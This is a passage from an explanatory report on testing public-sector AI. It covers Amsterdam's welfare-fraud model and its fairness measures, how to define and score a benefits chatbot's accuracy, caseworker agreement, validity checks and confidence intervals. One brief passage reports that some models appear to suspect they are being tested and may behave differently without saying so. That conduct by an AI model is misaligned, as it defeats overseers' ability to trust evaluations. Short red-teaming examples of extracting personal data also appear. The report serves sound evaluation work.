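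| Measure | Question it answers | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group did the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Of those it flagged, what share did not need investigating? | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | What share of the whole group did it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Of those who did not need investigating, what share did it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |

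Three of the measures make the model look biased against non-Dutch applicants. Dutch applicants did worse on the fourth, the false discovery rate, because a larger share of the Dutch people the model flagged had done nothing to justify an investigation. Both calculations are correct. When the true rate of problems differs between groups, a model generally cannot equalise all four measures at once.

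The city decided to equalise the false positive share because it considered needless investigations harmful and thought no group should face more of them than another. Out of every 1,000 applicants in each group, the original model wrongly flagged 137 Dutch people and 177 non-Dutch people. Equalising this share is a sensible choice, and the city gave a reason that others can dispute.

Before using the model, the city tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Caseworkers had also been biased, as they were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men.

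The city then reweighted the training data, giving more weight to Western applicants who had needed investigating and less to those who had not, and doing the reverse for non-Western applicants. On the same test, the difference between the two groups almost disappeared. However, the city corrected only for nationality, and the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

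In the Dutch government's algorithm register, the City of Amsterdam stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it could identify applications that deserved investigation better than a member of staff could. The tests on past applications supported the claim about equal treatment, at least for nationality.

From June to August 2023, the city used Smart Check on all incoming applications. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and it was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man. The city had meant to reduce the number of investigations, but the number rose, and investigators were hardly more likely to find a problem than under the old process. In late November, the city announced it would shelve the project.

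The threshold may be part of the explanation. More than half the cases in the training data had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers had normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. A threshold chosen on that data will probably flag too many applicants in real use. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain. Chance may have contributed, since the pilot lasted only three months.

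Smart Check completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. Having caseworkers screen a random half of the applications would have shown whether the model was worse than the staff or whether that summer's applications were unusual.

Data protection law prevented Lighthouse Reports from seeing individual records, so the city ran the newsroom's tests and returned the totals. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. The newsroom found no sign that anyone had altered the figures, and the city would have had little reason to invent results that embarrassed it.

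Following the published advice did not give Amsterdam a fair model, but the city found that out within months, and the pilot led it to stop. By contrast, Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and the French benefits agency CNAF confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. The advice was weakest on the decision to deploy, because it did not specify how much evidence from past applications would justify using the model on live ones.

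### Effects on the people served

Amsterdam counted the people its model wrongly flagged, but governments more often count the hours that AI saves. In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute published *Measuring up*, a briefing by Sumedha Deshmukh and Matt Davies on claims about AI and productivity in the UK public sector. Markson (2026) reports in *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* that most of the studies the briefing examined measured savings in time or cost, but not whether services had become better or fairer.

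Some of the methods favour a good result because they cannot show that an AI tool wastes time. Imogen Parker, an associate director at the institute, explains that some studies ask staff to estimate how much time AI has saved them but give no option for tasks that took longer (Parker, 2026, in *Measuring up*, an article about the briefing). The results matter because government estimates of savings and productivity gains, which run as high as £45 billion a year, have informed spending decisions.

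Even an accurate figure for time saved is little evidence of how a tool affects the public. In the institute's research on transcription tools, social workers hoped to spend the time they saved with the people they help, but some managers implied that caseloads might rise instead. The time saved would be the same either way, but each client would get more attention only if the social workers could use it as they hoped.

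The problem extends beyond Britain. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) finds that governments use AI in 35 of the 36 countries it covers, and that difficulty in measuring AI's impact contributes to a growing number of pilots with little potential to scale. If a pilot recorded only time saved, officials have a weak basis for deciding whether to expand the system or close it.

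Governments have data on what the public expects from their use of AI. In a 2025 survey described in the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), people rated their confidence in six possible outcomes. On average across OECD countries, 43 per cent were confident that government AI would tailor services better to individual needs, but only 35 per cent that it would treat people fairly and 32 per cent that it would protect personal information. Thirty-five per cent were not confident in any of the six outcomes.

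These results measure trust, not trustworthiness, and many respondents had probably never knowingly dealt with a government AI system. A benefits office could still use the results to decide what to publish, because people who doubt that AI will be fair are more likely to want error rates for each group than another estimate of savings.

### Four gaps, and how far developers share them

The complaints from public bodies and the people who study them fall into four groups.

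| Gap | Main evidence | Do developers share it? |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the supplier's evidence | Johnson and colleagues | Yes, when they build on another company's model |
| Too few staff who can judge the evidence | Johnson and colleagues; Public Accounts Committee | Partly; they have more technical staff but little time for testing |
| Too many or overlapping rules | GAO | Partly; they complain more about missing standards |
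| No measure of effects on citizens | *Measuring up*; OECD | Partly; they also struggle to connect scores with results in use |

Lack of access to information is the gap that guidance alone is least likely to close, because the vendor has the information and may lose a sale by revealing it. A developer who rents a language model has a similar problem but can usually send it thousands of test questions before choosing, which a city cannot do if it has to sign a contract first.

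The lack of evidence about effects is probably more serious for public bodies than for companies. If a company's product gets worse, it may notice customers leaving. Claimants stay with a public office whatever its chatbot tells them. Those who wrongly conclude that they are not entitled to anything may never complain, so the office will learn about them only if it looks for them.

### Whether more guidance would help

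Some people who study public services doubt that another framework would help. The Productivity Institute's *An Old Challenge in the New Era* argues that the main barrier to using AI well is a persistent lack of basic capabilities inside public bodies. On this view, another framework could make things worse, because the few employees who understand error rates would have one more form to complete and would do less testing. M-25-21 reflects a similar concern, since it tells agencies to write risk policies with "the minimum number of requirements necessary" for trustworthy use.

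Brunel University's *Report on Informed AI Adoption in Government*, based on a review of more than 40 empirical studies, recommends that public bodies assess their readiness before they buy AI. The assessment is another document to write, but it could save work if an office with nobody to evaluate a chatbot decides to delay buying one as a result.

The objection is convincing for guidance that adds activities and paperwork, but weaker for guidance that saves public bodies some of the work. Several of the city employees wanted clear thresholds, and some wanted a third party to vet products for them. If a national body wrote 500 realistic questions about benefit rules, had specialists agree on the answers and suggested a pass mark, every benefits office could use them without hiring a statistician. Each office would still need some local questions and someone to check that the national ones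 suited its claimants, but that would be much less work than designing a test from scratch.

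## Defining the system, the claim and the metric

An office without a ready-made test has to design its own, and it can do most of that work before asking the software any questions. Suppose a benefits office has an AI assistant that answers claimants' written questions in English and Spanish, and the office wants to show that the answers are correct. Before choosing test questions, it has to decide which software it is testing, who will use it, and what counts as a correct answer.

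### The system under test

The office begins with a record of everything that could change an answer.

| Part | The office's entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Vendor's name for it, version number and settings |
| Instructions | Prompt version 12, the same for both languages |
| Data source | Benefit rules in force on 1 November 2026 |
| Filters | Block questions about immigration status |
| Interface | Public web page, no login, no memory of earlier conversations |
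| Human checks | None before the claimant sees the answer |

If someone updates the rules during the test, the results from before and after the update describe different systems. The UK government's testing framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, warns that without version control a team cannot reproduce faults or track quality over time. A product name does not identify the version, because a vendor can change the model and keep the name. If the vendor gives no version number, the office can at least save the date and full text of every answer.

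A recent dispute about voting information depended on this kind of detail. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products, including ChatGPT and Claude. Its founder reported the results in October. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9 per cent of the October answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The rate was one in ten for ChatGPT and one in three for Claude.

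Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, which lets programmers send questions to a model without going through the website. The company told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may therefore have been inactive (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, November 2026). The nonprofit replied that it had got similar results on the web interface.

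The objection is fair in principle, because the choice of interface can change the result completely. Before three German state elections in 2024, the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch questioned Google's Gemini through the developer interface and found that between 45 and 60 per cent of the answers were inaccurate. In the browser, Gemini blocked election questions very effectively, so most people who used the website would have got no answer instead of a wrong one.

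The nonprofit's reply is the right kind of evidence, but its strength depends on how many questions the testers repeated and whether both interfaces received the same ones. Sending the same 100 questions through both interfaces on the same day and comparing the answers one by one would be more convincing than two similar averages. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports a separate test in June 2026, in which 64 per cent of Claude's English answers were accurate and complete, against 89 per cent of ChatGPT's. This test cannot settle the matter because it also used developer interfaces for both, which the paper acknowledges may lack the instructions, filters and election safeguards of the consumer products.

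Which interface to test depends on the claim. A claim about what voters see requires results from the website. An office that builds its own assistant on a rented model will usually reach that model through the developer interface, so it would learn more from results obtained there, although they would not reflect its own prompt and rule database. A good description identifies the system that produced the numbers. For example, States United's *AI and Elections* lists three conditions for its tests in early 2026: a free ChatGPT account, Google's AI in a private browsing session, and Google's AI on an account with a history of visits to election-sceptic pages.

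### Users, uses and other people affected

The assistant's users include claimants and the relatives and advisers who ask on their behalf. Its answers also affect people who don't use it, such as a partner whose payments depend on the same claim and caseworkers who have to correct mistakes.

The office intends the assistant to explain rules, not to decide claims. The test should include questions like "Am I entitled?" even though the office would prefer that nobody asked them. The office should also list the uses it leaves out, such as questions about appeals, in keeping with NIST's rule on unmeasured risks.

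### A claim that could turn out false

The office's first draft of the claim might be "our assistant provides accurate and trustworthy information in two languages". No test result could contradict this, since even a poor assistant provides some accurate information. A better version is that caseworkers judge at least 95 per cent of the assistant's answers correct. A result of 91 per cent would show this claim to be false.

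The claim also needs to state which questions it covers, such as all written questions from claimants during November. Otherwise the office could reach 95 per cent by testing only easy questions. Justifying the 95 per cent figure is a separate task.

The office should also commit in advance to reporting each language separately. If one question in five is in Spanish, an assistant that gets 98 per cent right in English and 83 per cent right in Spanish still scores 95 per cent overall.

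The claim is deliberately worded as what "caseworkers judge" correct, because caseworkers may share a misunderstanding of the rules and their judgment is not always correct. This wording makes the possible difference clear, and the office can then check how large it is.

### Breaking "correct" into observable parts

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluating generative AI is a social-science measurement problem. Social scientists have spent decades measuring constructs whose meaning people dispute, such as ideology and democracy. People also dispute what "mathematical reasoning" and "demeaning language" mean.

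They separate four things that evaluators often conflate: the broad idea, an explicit definition of it, the instrument that applies the definition, and the resulting measurements. Suppose a team wants to measure how much a chatbot demeans social groups. It first chooses the groups, then defines demeaning text by observable patterns, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. Once it has this definition, it writes instructions for the people who will count those patterns in the chatbot's outputs.

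According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often go straight from a broad concept to a measurement instrument. Their choices about what the concept means then end up in code or scoring rules, where the people affected can hardly see them. A written definition gives others a chance to object. An advice charity that knows nothing about language models could still read the benefits office's definition of "correct" and point out that it ignores deadlines.

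After such a conversation, the office might decide that an answer is correct only if it

- states the rule in force on that day,
- applies the rule to the facts in the question,
- mentions any condition that could change the result, and
- gives the right next step and deadline.

An answer has to pass on all four. If the office averaged them, an answer that got only the deadline wrong would score 75 per cent, even though a claimant who followed it could lose the whole payment.

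Such choices can change the findings substantially. De la Fuente and colleagues counted an answer as incomplete if its core was right but a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. By that standard, 71 per cent of the English answers and 55 per cent of the Spanish ones were accurate and complete, a gap of 16 percentage points. If only outdated and inaccurate answers count as failures, the failure rates are 12 per cent in English and 18 per cent in Spanish, a gap of 6 points. Most of the difference between the languages therefore came from missing details. A developer who saw only these failure rates might think the Spanish answers needed little work.

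### Choosing what to count, and out of what

A metric needs a rule for counting refusals, errors and missing answers. In Gardner's figures, voting questions asked in Spanish led to one of these outcomes 32 per cent of the time, against 14 per cent for the same questions in English. An accuracy score based only on the answers given would not show this difference. The Spanish test covered only four questions in three states, so the exact gap may not hold more widely.

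The benefits office could count a refusal as wrong, leave it out, or report it separately. Counting refusals as wrong would lower the assistant's score for sending a difficult case to a caseworker, even though that may be the best thing it can do. If refusals were simply left out, the assistant could pass by refusing every hard question. The office therefore calculates its 95 per cent figure from the answers given and publishes the share of questions refused beside it.

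The denominator of a percentage can also surprise readers. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported a "hallucination rate" of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. This means that the model guessed on 59 per cent of the questions it could not answer correctly, not that 59 per cent of all its answers were false.

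Two invented assistants, each with 1,000 questions, show how misleading the name can be.

| Result | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 900 | 500 |
| Wrong answers | 60 | 100 |
| Refusals | 40 | 400 |
| "Hallucination rate" | 60 of 100, or 60% | 100 of 500, or 20% |
| Wrong answers out of all questions | 6% | 10% |

Assistant B has a third of Assistant A's hallucination rate but gives more people false information. The rate is a sensible measure of how readily a model guesses when it does not know, but a poor measure of how likely a claimant is to be misinformed, which is what the benefits office cares about. An assessor who receives a percentage from a vendor should always ask for the two counts used to calculate it.

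### Whether two caseworkers agree

The office's metric depends on human judgement, so the office has to find out whether different caseworkers would give the same marks. Suppose two of them independently mark the same 400 answers. Each marks 374 correct, or 93.5 per cent, but they disagree about 24 answers. Comparing only the totals would not reveal this disagreement.

| | Second caseworker: correct | Second caseworker: wrong | Total |
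|---|---|---|---|
| First caseworker: correct | 362 | 12 | 374 |
| First caseworker: wrong | 12 | 14 | 26 |
| Total | 374 | 26 | 400 |

They agree on 362 + 14 = 376 answers, or 94 per cent. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because two people who mark nearly every answer as correct will agree most of the time even if they never read the answers. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa to correct for chance agreement.

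The calculation starts with how often the caseworkers would agree if their marks were unrelated. Each marks 93.5 per cent of answers as correct, so both would mark an answer correct in 87.4 per cent of cases (0.935 × 0.935) and wrong in 0.4 per cent (0.065 × 0.065). They would therefore agree on about 87.8 per cent of answers by chance alone.

That leaves 12.2 percentage points between chance and perfect agreement, and the caseworkers achieved 6.2 of them. Kappa is the ratio:

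kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.940 − 0.878) ÷ (1 − 0.878) ≈ 0.51

A widely used 1977 scale by Richard Landis and Gary Koch labels values between 0.41 and 0.60 "moderate", though they admitted that their cut-offs were arbitrary. The table shows the problem more clearly, because the caseworkers agreed on only 14 of the 38 answers that at least one of them faulted. Although they agree about good answers, they often disagree about the bad ones, which the test is supposed to find.

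The caseworkers' disagreement is enough to decide whether the office's claim holds. If an answer counts as correct only when both caseworkers mark it correct, the assistant scores 362 out of 400, or 90.5 per cent, and falls short of the claimed 95 per cent. If one caseworker's approval is enough, it scores 386, or 96.5 per cent, and meets the claim. If a third caseworker settles the 24 disputed answers, the assistant reaches 95 per cent only if at least 18 of them are marked correct. The office should write down its rule before anyone sees the marks.

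Reading the disputed answers is usually the quickest way to improve agreement. For example, the caseworkers may find that one of them accepts an answer that leaves out the savings limit and the other does not. The office can then add a rule to the marking guide, but it should check the new guide on fresh answers because the caseworkers have already discussed the old ones.

Kappa falls when one mark is much more common than the other, which is a well-known weakness. If each caseworker had marked half of the 400 answers wrong and they had still disagreed on 24, chance agreement would have been 50 per cent and kappa 0.88. A better assistant has fewer answers marked wrong, so it can lower kappa even when the caseworkers are just as careful. Published values also come from different formulas. The Brennan–Prediger version assumes that chance spreads marks evenly over the available categories, so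 it would give 0.88 for the two caseworkers' actual marks. Anyone who reports kappa should name the version and publish the table.

### Checking validity before collecting data

Two caseworkers could agree on every mark and still be marking the wrong questions or using outdated rules. This is a problem of validity, and the office can check for much of it before the main test. Makers of published benchmarks often give readers little help in judging validity. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. Of these benchmarks, 78.2 per cent came with a definition of what they measured, but 47.8 per cent of the definitions were contested. Only 16.0 per cent of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4 per cent offered evidence of validity.

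Even the last figure is generous, because it counts any evidence, good or bad. The review covers papers from 2018 to 2024 and leaves out tests that companies released without peer review, so practice elsewhere may be better or worse. The reviewers' judgements also varied. When two of them checked a sample of 46 papers, their average agreement was 0.524 on the Brennan–Prediger kappa, so the percentages that depend on judgement, such as the share of contested definitions, are only approximate.

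Wallach and colleagues describe seven ways to examine validity, and an office with limited time could concentrate on three questions.

A test has **content validity** if it covers what matters. To check this, the office can sort a few hundred real questions from its logs by topic and see whether the test has a similar mix. It should do this separately for Spanish, because translated English questions may not resemble what Spanish speakers ask. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10 per cent of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. They also point out that a convenient source can distort a test. For example, questions from a maths exam that bans calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict how a model handles larger numbers.

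To choose questions for their voting tests, Gardner's researchers copied popular Google autocomplete suggestions word for word, while de la Fuente and colleagues consulted current and former election officials. Autocomplete suggestions reflect what people really type, but probably into a search box, and people may write longer and messier questions to a chatbot. Officials know which mistakes make people lose their vote, but they may overlook questions that nobody brings to them. The benefits office could draw questions from both its logs and its caseworkers.

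**Criterion validity** is whether the marks match something outside the test. The closest of Wallach and colleagues' seven types of validity is predictive validity. The office could give 50 of the marked answers to a specialist in benefits law, who would work out the right result from the legislation without seeing the marks. If the specialist rejects ten answers that both caseworkers accepted, the caseworkers' marks are a poor measure of correctness.

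Checking that each answer matches the source it cites is not enough, because the source itself may be wrong. On 20 October 2026 a polling firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had fabricated survey data. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) identifies 869 chatbot answers that had repeated the firm's polls, mostly citing reputable-looking websites that collect polls. Many of these answers would have passed that check. Similarly, the benefits assistant could quote its rule database perfectly and still be wrong because the database was out of date.

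The office is better placed than most evaluators of generative AI because it can check answers to most benefits questions against legislation, and ultimately against the decision of a court or tribunal. Wallach and colleagues stress that abstract concepts have no universally agreed labels to compare against. If the office also wanted to measure whether the assistant is respectful, it would have no such authority to consult and would need more of the other checks. One of these is a check of discriminant validity, which tests whether the scores follow something they should not. For instance, the office could test whether caseworkers give higher marks to longer answers regardless of content.

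**What will people do because of the measurement?** Wallach and colleagues call this consequential validity. In their example, a company measures demeaning text to suppress it, but ends up blocking replies to people from the groups it meant to protect when they ask for help writing about their own lives. At the benefits office, a bonus for reaching 95 per cent would encourage the vendor to make the assistant refuse more questions. Publishing the score could also lead claimants to stop checking important answers with a caseworker.

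The education researcher James Popham argued in 1997 that consequences do not belong under validity. He thought test makers should study them, but that a measurement can be accurate even if people misuse it. The distinction is reasonable but makes little practical difference to the office, which needs to anticipate the refusals either way.

The broader argument by Wallach and colleagues is persuasive about definitions, because the voting results change so much depending on what "correct" means. But their position paper does not test whether teams that follow the framework produce better evaluations or make better decisions. For a narrow factual claim like the benefits office's, two pages of definitions and a few days of checks may be enough.

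### Which complaints this answers, and the cost

These steps deal most directly with two of the developers' complaints, that principles do not translate into metrics and that public tests do not fit their products. The office has turned "accurate" into a number it can calculate, using questions from its own claimants. It has also checked the validity of its own test, so it no longer has to assume that a test is good. The steps only partly address the complaint that results do not show what to repair. Marking the four parts of correctness separately would show that the assistant often leaves out deadlines, but not whether the prompt, the search or the model is at fault.

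The steps leave two other complaints unresolved. Writing a claim does not decide who should test it, so the office still has to name someone. The steps also add to the cost. If marking an answer takes three minutes, two caseworkers who each mark all 400 answers need 40 hours in total, before anyone settles a dispute or revises the guide. Some markers must also read Spanish well. For people who lack time or money, Wallach and colleagues reply that the framework does not require consulting social scientists or other experts, although they recommend it when much depends on the result. Forgoing that consultation saves money, but someone still has to mark the answers.

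The office could save time by having the second caseworker mark every answer that the first marked wrong, plus a random sample of the rest, without knowing which are which. It would then have to give the sampled answers more weight when it calculated agreement, since each one stands for several that only the first caseworker marked. This is better than having the second caseworker mark only 100 of the answers, which would save 15 hours. With about 6.5 per cent of answers wrong, those 100 would contain only six or seven wrong ones, too few to tell whether the caseworkers recognise the same mistakes.

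## Running the tests and stating the uncertainty

Once the benefits office has defined a correct answer and written its marking rule, it has to decide where the test questions will come from and how many it needs. It also has to report the result and show how much of it could be due to chance.

### Four kinds of test

| Kind of test | What it can show | Main cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
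| Public benchmark | How a model compares with others on the same tasks | Computing time | The model may have seen the questions, or they may not resemble the real ones |
| Test built for the use | How often the system answers this office's questions correctly | Collecting questions and marking answers | The sample may miss some users, or the developer may tune the system to it |
| Adversarial testing | What people can make the system do on purpose | Skilled testers | Testers who find nothing may not have tried the right attack |
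| Trial with real users | What people ask, understand and do next | Time, supervision and possible harm | Volunteers under supervision may not behave like ordinary users |

Public benchmarks are the cheapest option, and the US government has drafted advice on running them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces the draft, AI 800-2, which NIST released on 30 January 2026 for comment until 31 March. A guide from July 2026 still cites the draft, so an assessor should check for a final version before quoting it as NIST's settled view. Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026) reports that the draft recommends automated benchmarks for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time. Questions about benefits meet the first two conditions fairly well but not the third, because some of the reference answers become wrong whenever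 the rules change.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from ten jurisdictions, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026. The guide warns that training on a benchmark's format, and not just on its questions, may raise a model's score. NIST reduces this risk in its own testing programme by keeping the questions private. A model with internet access may also look up the answers during the test, so the guide advises switching access off unless the task needs it. But if the finished product searches the web, testing it without internet access means testing a different system.

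A test built for the intended use gives the best evidence for the office's claim, provided the questions are a random sample of what claimants ask. Caseworkers who pick questions from memory will probably remember the unusual ones. Even a random sample from the logs leaves out people who gave up before typing anything.

The developer can also make a good test unreliable by using its questions to adjust the system. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and recommends keeping the questions for adjustment separate from those for the final score. As a starting point, it suggests 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for adjustment and 20 to 30 per cent for the final test, plus a handful for early experiments. The same rule applies after a failed test. If the vendor reads the wrong answers, rewrites the prompt and repeats the same questions, the score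 will almost certainly rise, but the office needs new questions to find out whether the assistant has improved.

In adversarial testing, or red teaming, testers deliberately try to cause failures, such as getting the assistant to invent an entitlement or reveal personal details that someone left in its rule database. If 30 of 200 attacks succeed, the office has found a serious weakness, but it can't conclude that 15 per cent of ordinary conversations go wrong, because ordinary claimants aren't trying to cause failures.

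Only a trial with users can show whether a claimant understands a correct answer and then meets the deadline. The office could give some volunteers the assistant and others only the existing website, and compare how many in each group work out what to do next. Researchers call this an uplift study because it measures how much the AI adds to what people can already do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to such evaluations.

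NIST tried combining these approaches in a pilot called ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI). Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe how five organisations submitted seven applications for model testing, red teaming and field testing with people. The applications covered three scenarios, including a meal planner. The evaluators annotated the conversations and gave the testers questionnaires. Seven applications are too few to show how often field testing finds a problem that the two cheaper methods miss, so the case for adding it rests mainly on the argument that people do things developers don't expect.

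Some 2026 models also show signs of suspecting that they are being tested. If a model behaves differently during a test, a good result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. The International Network adds that a model may suspect it is being tested without saying so.

### What 374 correct answers out of 400 show

The office draws 300 English and 100 Spanish questions at random from those claimants asked in November. After a third caseworker settles the disputed marks, 374 of the 400 answers, or 93.5 per cent, count as correct. The office had claimed at least 95 per cent.

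A different set of 400 questions would probably have given a slightly different score. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives a range for the true rate, which is the rate the office would find if it could mark every answer to questions of this kind. The "95 per cent" means that if the office repeated the exercise many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true rate.

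The textbook 95 per cent confidence interval is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed score as a proportion and *n* is the number of answers. It works badly for small tests and for scores near 0 or 100 per cent. If an assistant answers all of 20 questions correctly, the formula gives an interval from 100 to 100 per cent, which implies that there is no uncertainty about its true score. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of tests with known true scores. With 100 questions, the textbook interval contained the true score only 92.5 per cent of the time.

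They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

interval = [*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 95 per cent confidence, *z* is 1.96. The extra terms pull the middle of the interval slightly towards 50 per cent, roughly as if the office had added two correct and two wrong answers. For the Spanish questions, *p* is 0.86 and *n* is 100, so the interval is (0.8792 ± 0.0707) ÷ 1.0384, or 77.9 to 91.5 per cent. For the assistant that answered all 20 questions correctly, the Wilson interval is 83.9 to 100 per cent.

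Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, also found in simulations that the Wilson interval was much more accurate than the textbook one, although she slightly prefers Agresti–Coull, a simplified version of Wilson. An office can safely use either Wilson or Agresti–Coull.

| Questions | Correct | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 288 of 300 | 96% | 93.1% to 97.7% |
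| Spanish | 86 of 100 | 86% | 77.9% to 91.5% |
| Together | 374 of 400 | 93.5% | 90.6% to 95.5% |

The total is too uncertain to confirm or refute the claim. Its interval includes the office's figure of 95 per cent, so the true rate could be slightly higher or several points lower. The total also depends on the mix of languages. A quarter of the test questions were in Spanish. If Spanish speakers ask only a tenth of the real questions, the office should weight the scores for the two languages to match, which gives exactly 95 per cent.

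The office's own evidence refutes the claim for Spanish speakers, because the whole interval lies below 95 per cent. If the assistant really got 95 per cent of Spanish questions right, a random sample of 100 would contain 14 or more wrong answers only about once in 2,000 tests. The office was right to commit, before it saw any marks, to reporting each language, because if it had looked through ten or twenty subgroups afterwards, one might well have looked bad by chance.

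The assistant scored 96 per cent in English, which is above the office's figure of 95 per cent, but its true rate could still be as low as 93.1 per cent. With 300 questions, it would have needed 293 correct answers to put the whole interval above 95 per cent. If it kept scoring 96 per cent, the office would need about 1,825 English questions to do the same. At three minutes per answer, that would take two caseworkers about 180 hours in total. To demonstrate 95 per cent with a reasonable amount of work, an office therefore needs an assistant that scores well above 95 per cent. The office still has to decide separately whether 96 per cent with this much uncertainty is good enough for launch.

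The interval accounts only for random sampling error. It doesn't account for outdated rules in the marking guide, a biased choice of questions, or disagreement between markers. That disagreement could have put the total anywhere from 90.5 to 96.5 per cent, a wider range than the interval.

### When the testers find no failures

The office also asks testers to try to extract personal data from the assistant, and all 300 attempts fail. It would be wrong to report that the assistant doesn't leak personal data, because 300 attempts could easily miss a rare leak.

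To find out how common leaks could still be, suppose each attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding. The chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which equals 0.05 when *p* is 0.00994, or about 1 per cent. If the true rate were higher, the testers would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of finding no leaks. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives roughly the same limit, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

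A rate of 1 per cent may be far too high. If people made 10,000 similar attempts in a year, about 100 could succeed. To bring the limit down to one in 1,000, the testers would need 3,000 attempts without a leak.

The calculation also requires the attempts to be independent. Three hundred rewordings of one trick are much weaker evidence than 300 different tricks, because a filter that stops one rewording will probably stop most of the others. The limit also applies only to attacks like those the testers tried. An attacker who invents a better method may succeed every time, and no number of failed attempts with the old methods can rule that out.

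### Repeated runs and related questions

A language model's "temperature" setting controls how randomly it chooses words. Setting it to zero makes the model's answers vary less from run to run but does not always make them identical. One reason, according to the International Network, is that the provider's computers process requests in batches, which can affect the output. The guide therefore recommends running each question several times.

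Repeated runs show whether the assistant gets the same questions wrong each time, which a single run can't. Suppose it averages 86 per cent on the 100 Spanish questions over five runs. It might get the same 14 questions wrong every time, in which case someone should look at the rules behind them. Or it might get different questions wrong from run to run. Then two claimants with the same circumstances could receive different advice on the same day, which is a problem of equal treatment as well as accuracy.

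The office must not treat five runs of 100 questions as 500 independent answers, because an assistant that misreads the savings limit once will probably misread it again. A second answer to the same question therefore adds less information than an answer to a new one. Related questions cause the same problem. If the 100 Spanish questions came from only 25 conversations, one claimant's unusual circumstances could make the assistant fail four times.

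Anglin uses a correction from survey research called the design effect. For groups of equal size, it is

design effect = 1 + *r* × (*b* − 1)

where *b* is the number of answers in each group and *r* is how strongly results within a group resemble each other, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for identical results. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which then takes the place of *n* in the Wilson formula. The correlations in this table are invented, and the score is 86 per cent throughout.

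| How the office got its Spanish answers | Answers | Effective sample size | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 unrelated questions, one run each | 100 | 100 | 77.9% to 91.5% |
| 25 conversations with four questions each, *r* = 0.2 | 100 | About 63 | 75.3% to 92.5% |
| 100 unrelated questions, five runs each, *r* = 0.5 | 500 | About 167 | 79.9% to 90.5% |
| The same 500 answers, wrongly treated as independent | 500 | 500 | 82.7% to 88.8% |

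When the questions come from 25 conversations, the Spanish result still refutes the claim, but with more uncertainty than the office would have reported. With so few groups, Anglin recommends a further correction, which would widen that interval to between 74.6 and 92.8 per cent. In the last row, the office would report an interval little more than half as wide as the correct one. This mistake is easy to make because each row of a 500-row spreadsheet looks like a separate piece of evidence.

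How much the repeated runs help also depends on what the office wants to know. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* summarises its report AI 800-3, published in final form in February 2026. The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. With enough runs, the office could learn its assistant's benchmark accuracy on those 100 questions almost exactly, but it would still be uncertain how well the assistant answers similar questions that were not in the test.

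The office's claim covers all of November's questions, so the office needs to estimate generalized accuracy. Running 500 different questions once is better for this than running 100 questions five times, and the marking takes just as long. Repeats make more sense when suitable questions are scarce, or on a smaller sample to check consistency. A buyer should also ask whether a vendor's interval describes benchmark or generalized accuracy, because NIST found that two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy when the evidence does not show a difference in generalized accuracy. In that case, the buyer would not know which product will do better on next month's questions, even if one scored higher on the test.

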